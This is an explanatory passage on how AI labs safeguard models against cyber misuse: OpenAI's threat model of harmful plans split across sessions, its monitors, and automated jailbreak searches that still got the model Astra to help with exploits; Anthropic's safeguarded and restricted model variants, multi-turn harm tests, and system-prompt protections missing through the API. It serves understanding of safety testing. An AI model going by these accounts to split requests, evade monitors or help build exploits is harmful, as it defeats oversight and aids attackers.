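A guard that reads an entire conversation can still miss a plan that a user has split across several conversations. OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks includes acceptable-looking steps spread over sessions and accounts, and the company has given its monitors more context for users it considers high-risk. OpenAI warns that the added checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that don't appear to involve cybersecurity.

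When OpenAI tested Astra together with its safeguards, previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. Automated searches still found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. The searches had access to the model's chain of thought and the internal safety policies, which gave them an advantage over outside attackers.

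Anthropic makes a similar division in its product names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards added to Fable. Organizations must apply for access to Mythos. A test of Fable in those two fields therefore measures the model and its safeguards together.

The underlying Claude models have not improved steadily at handling multi-turn conversations. Like Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 showed no clear overall gain over an earlier model. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 performed in line with Opus 4.8, though its answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than is desirable for reducing harm. However, Opus 5 produced fewer failed and borderline answers in a new multi-turn test on elections.

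Safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Someone who uses the model through the API without a system prompt doesn't get that added protection.
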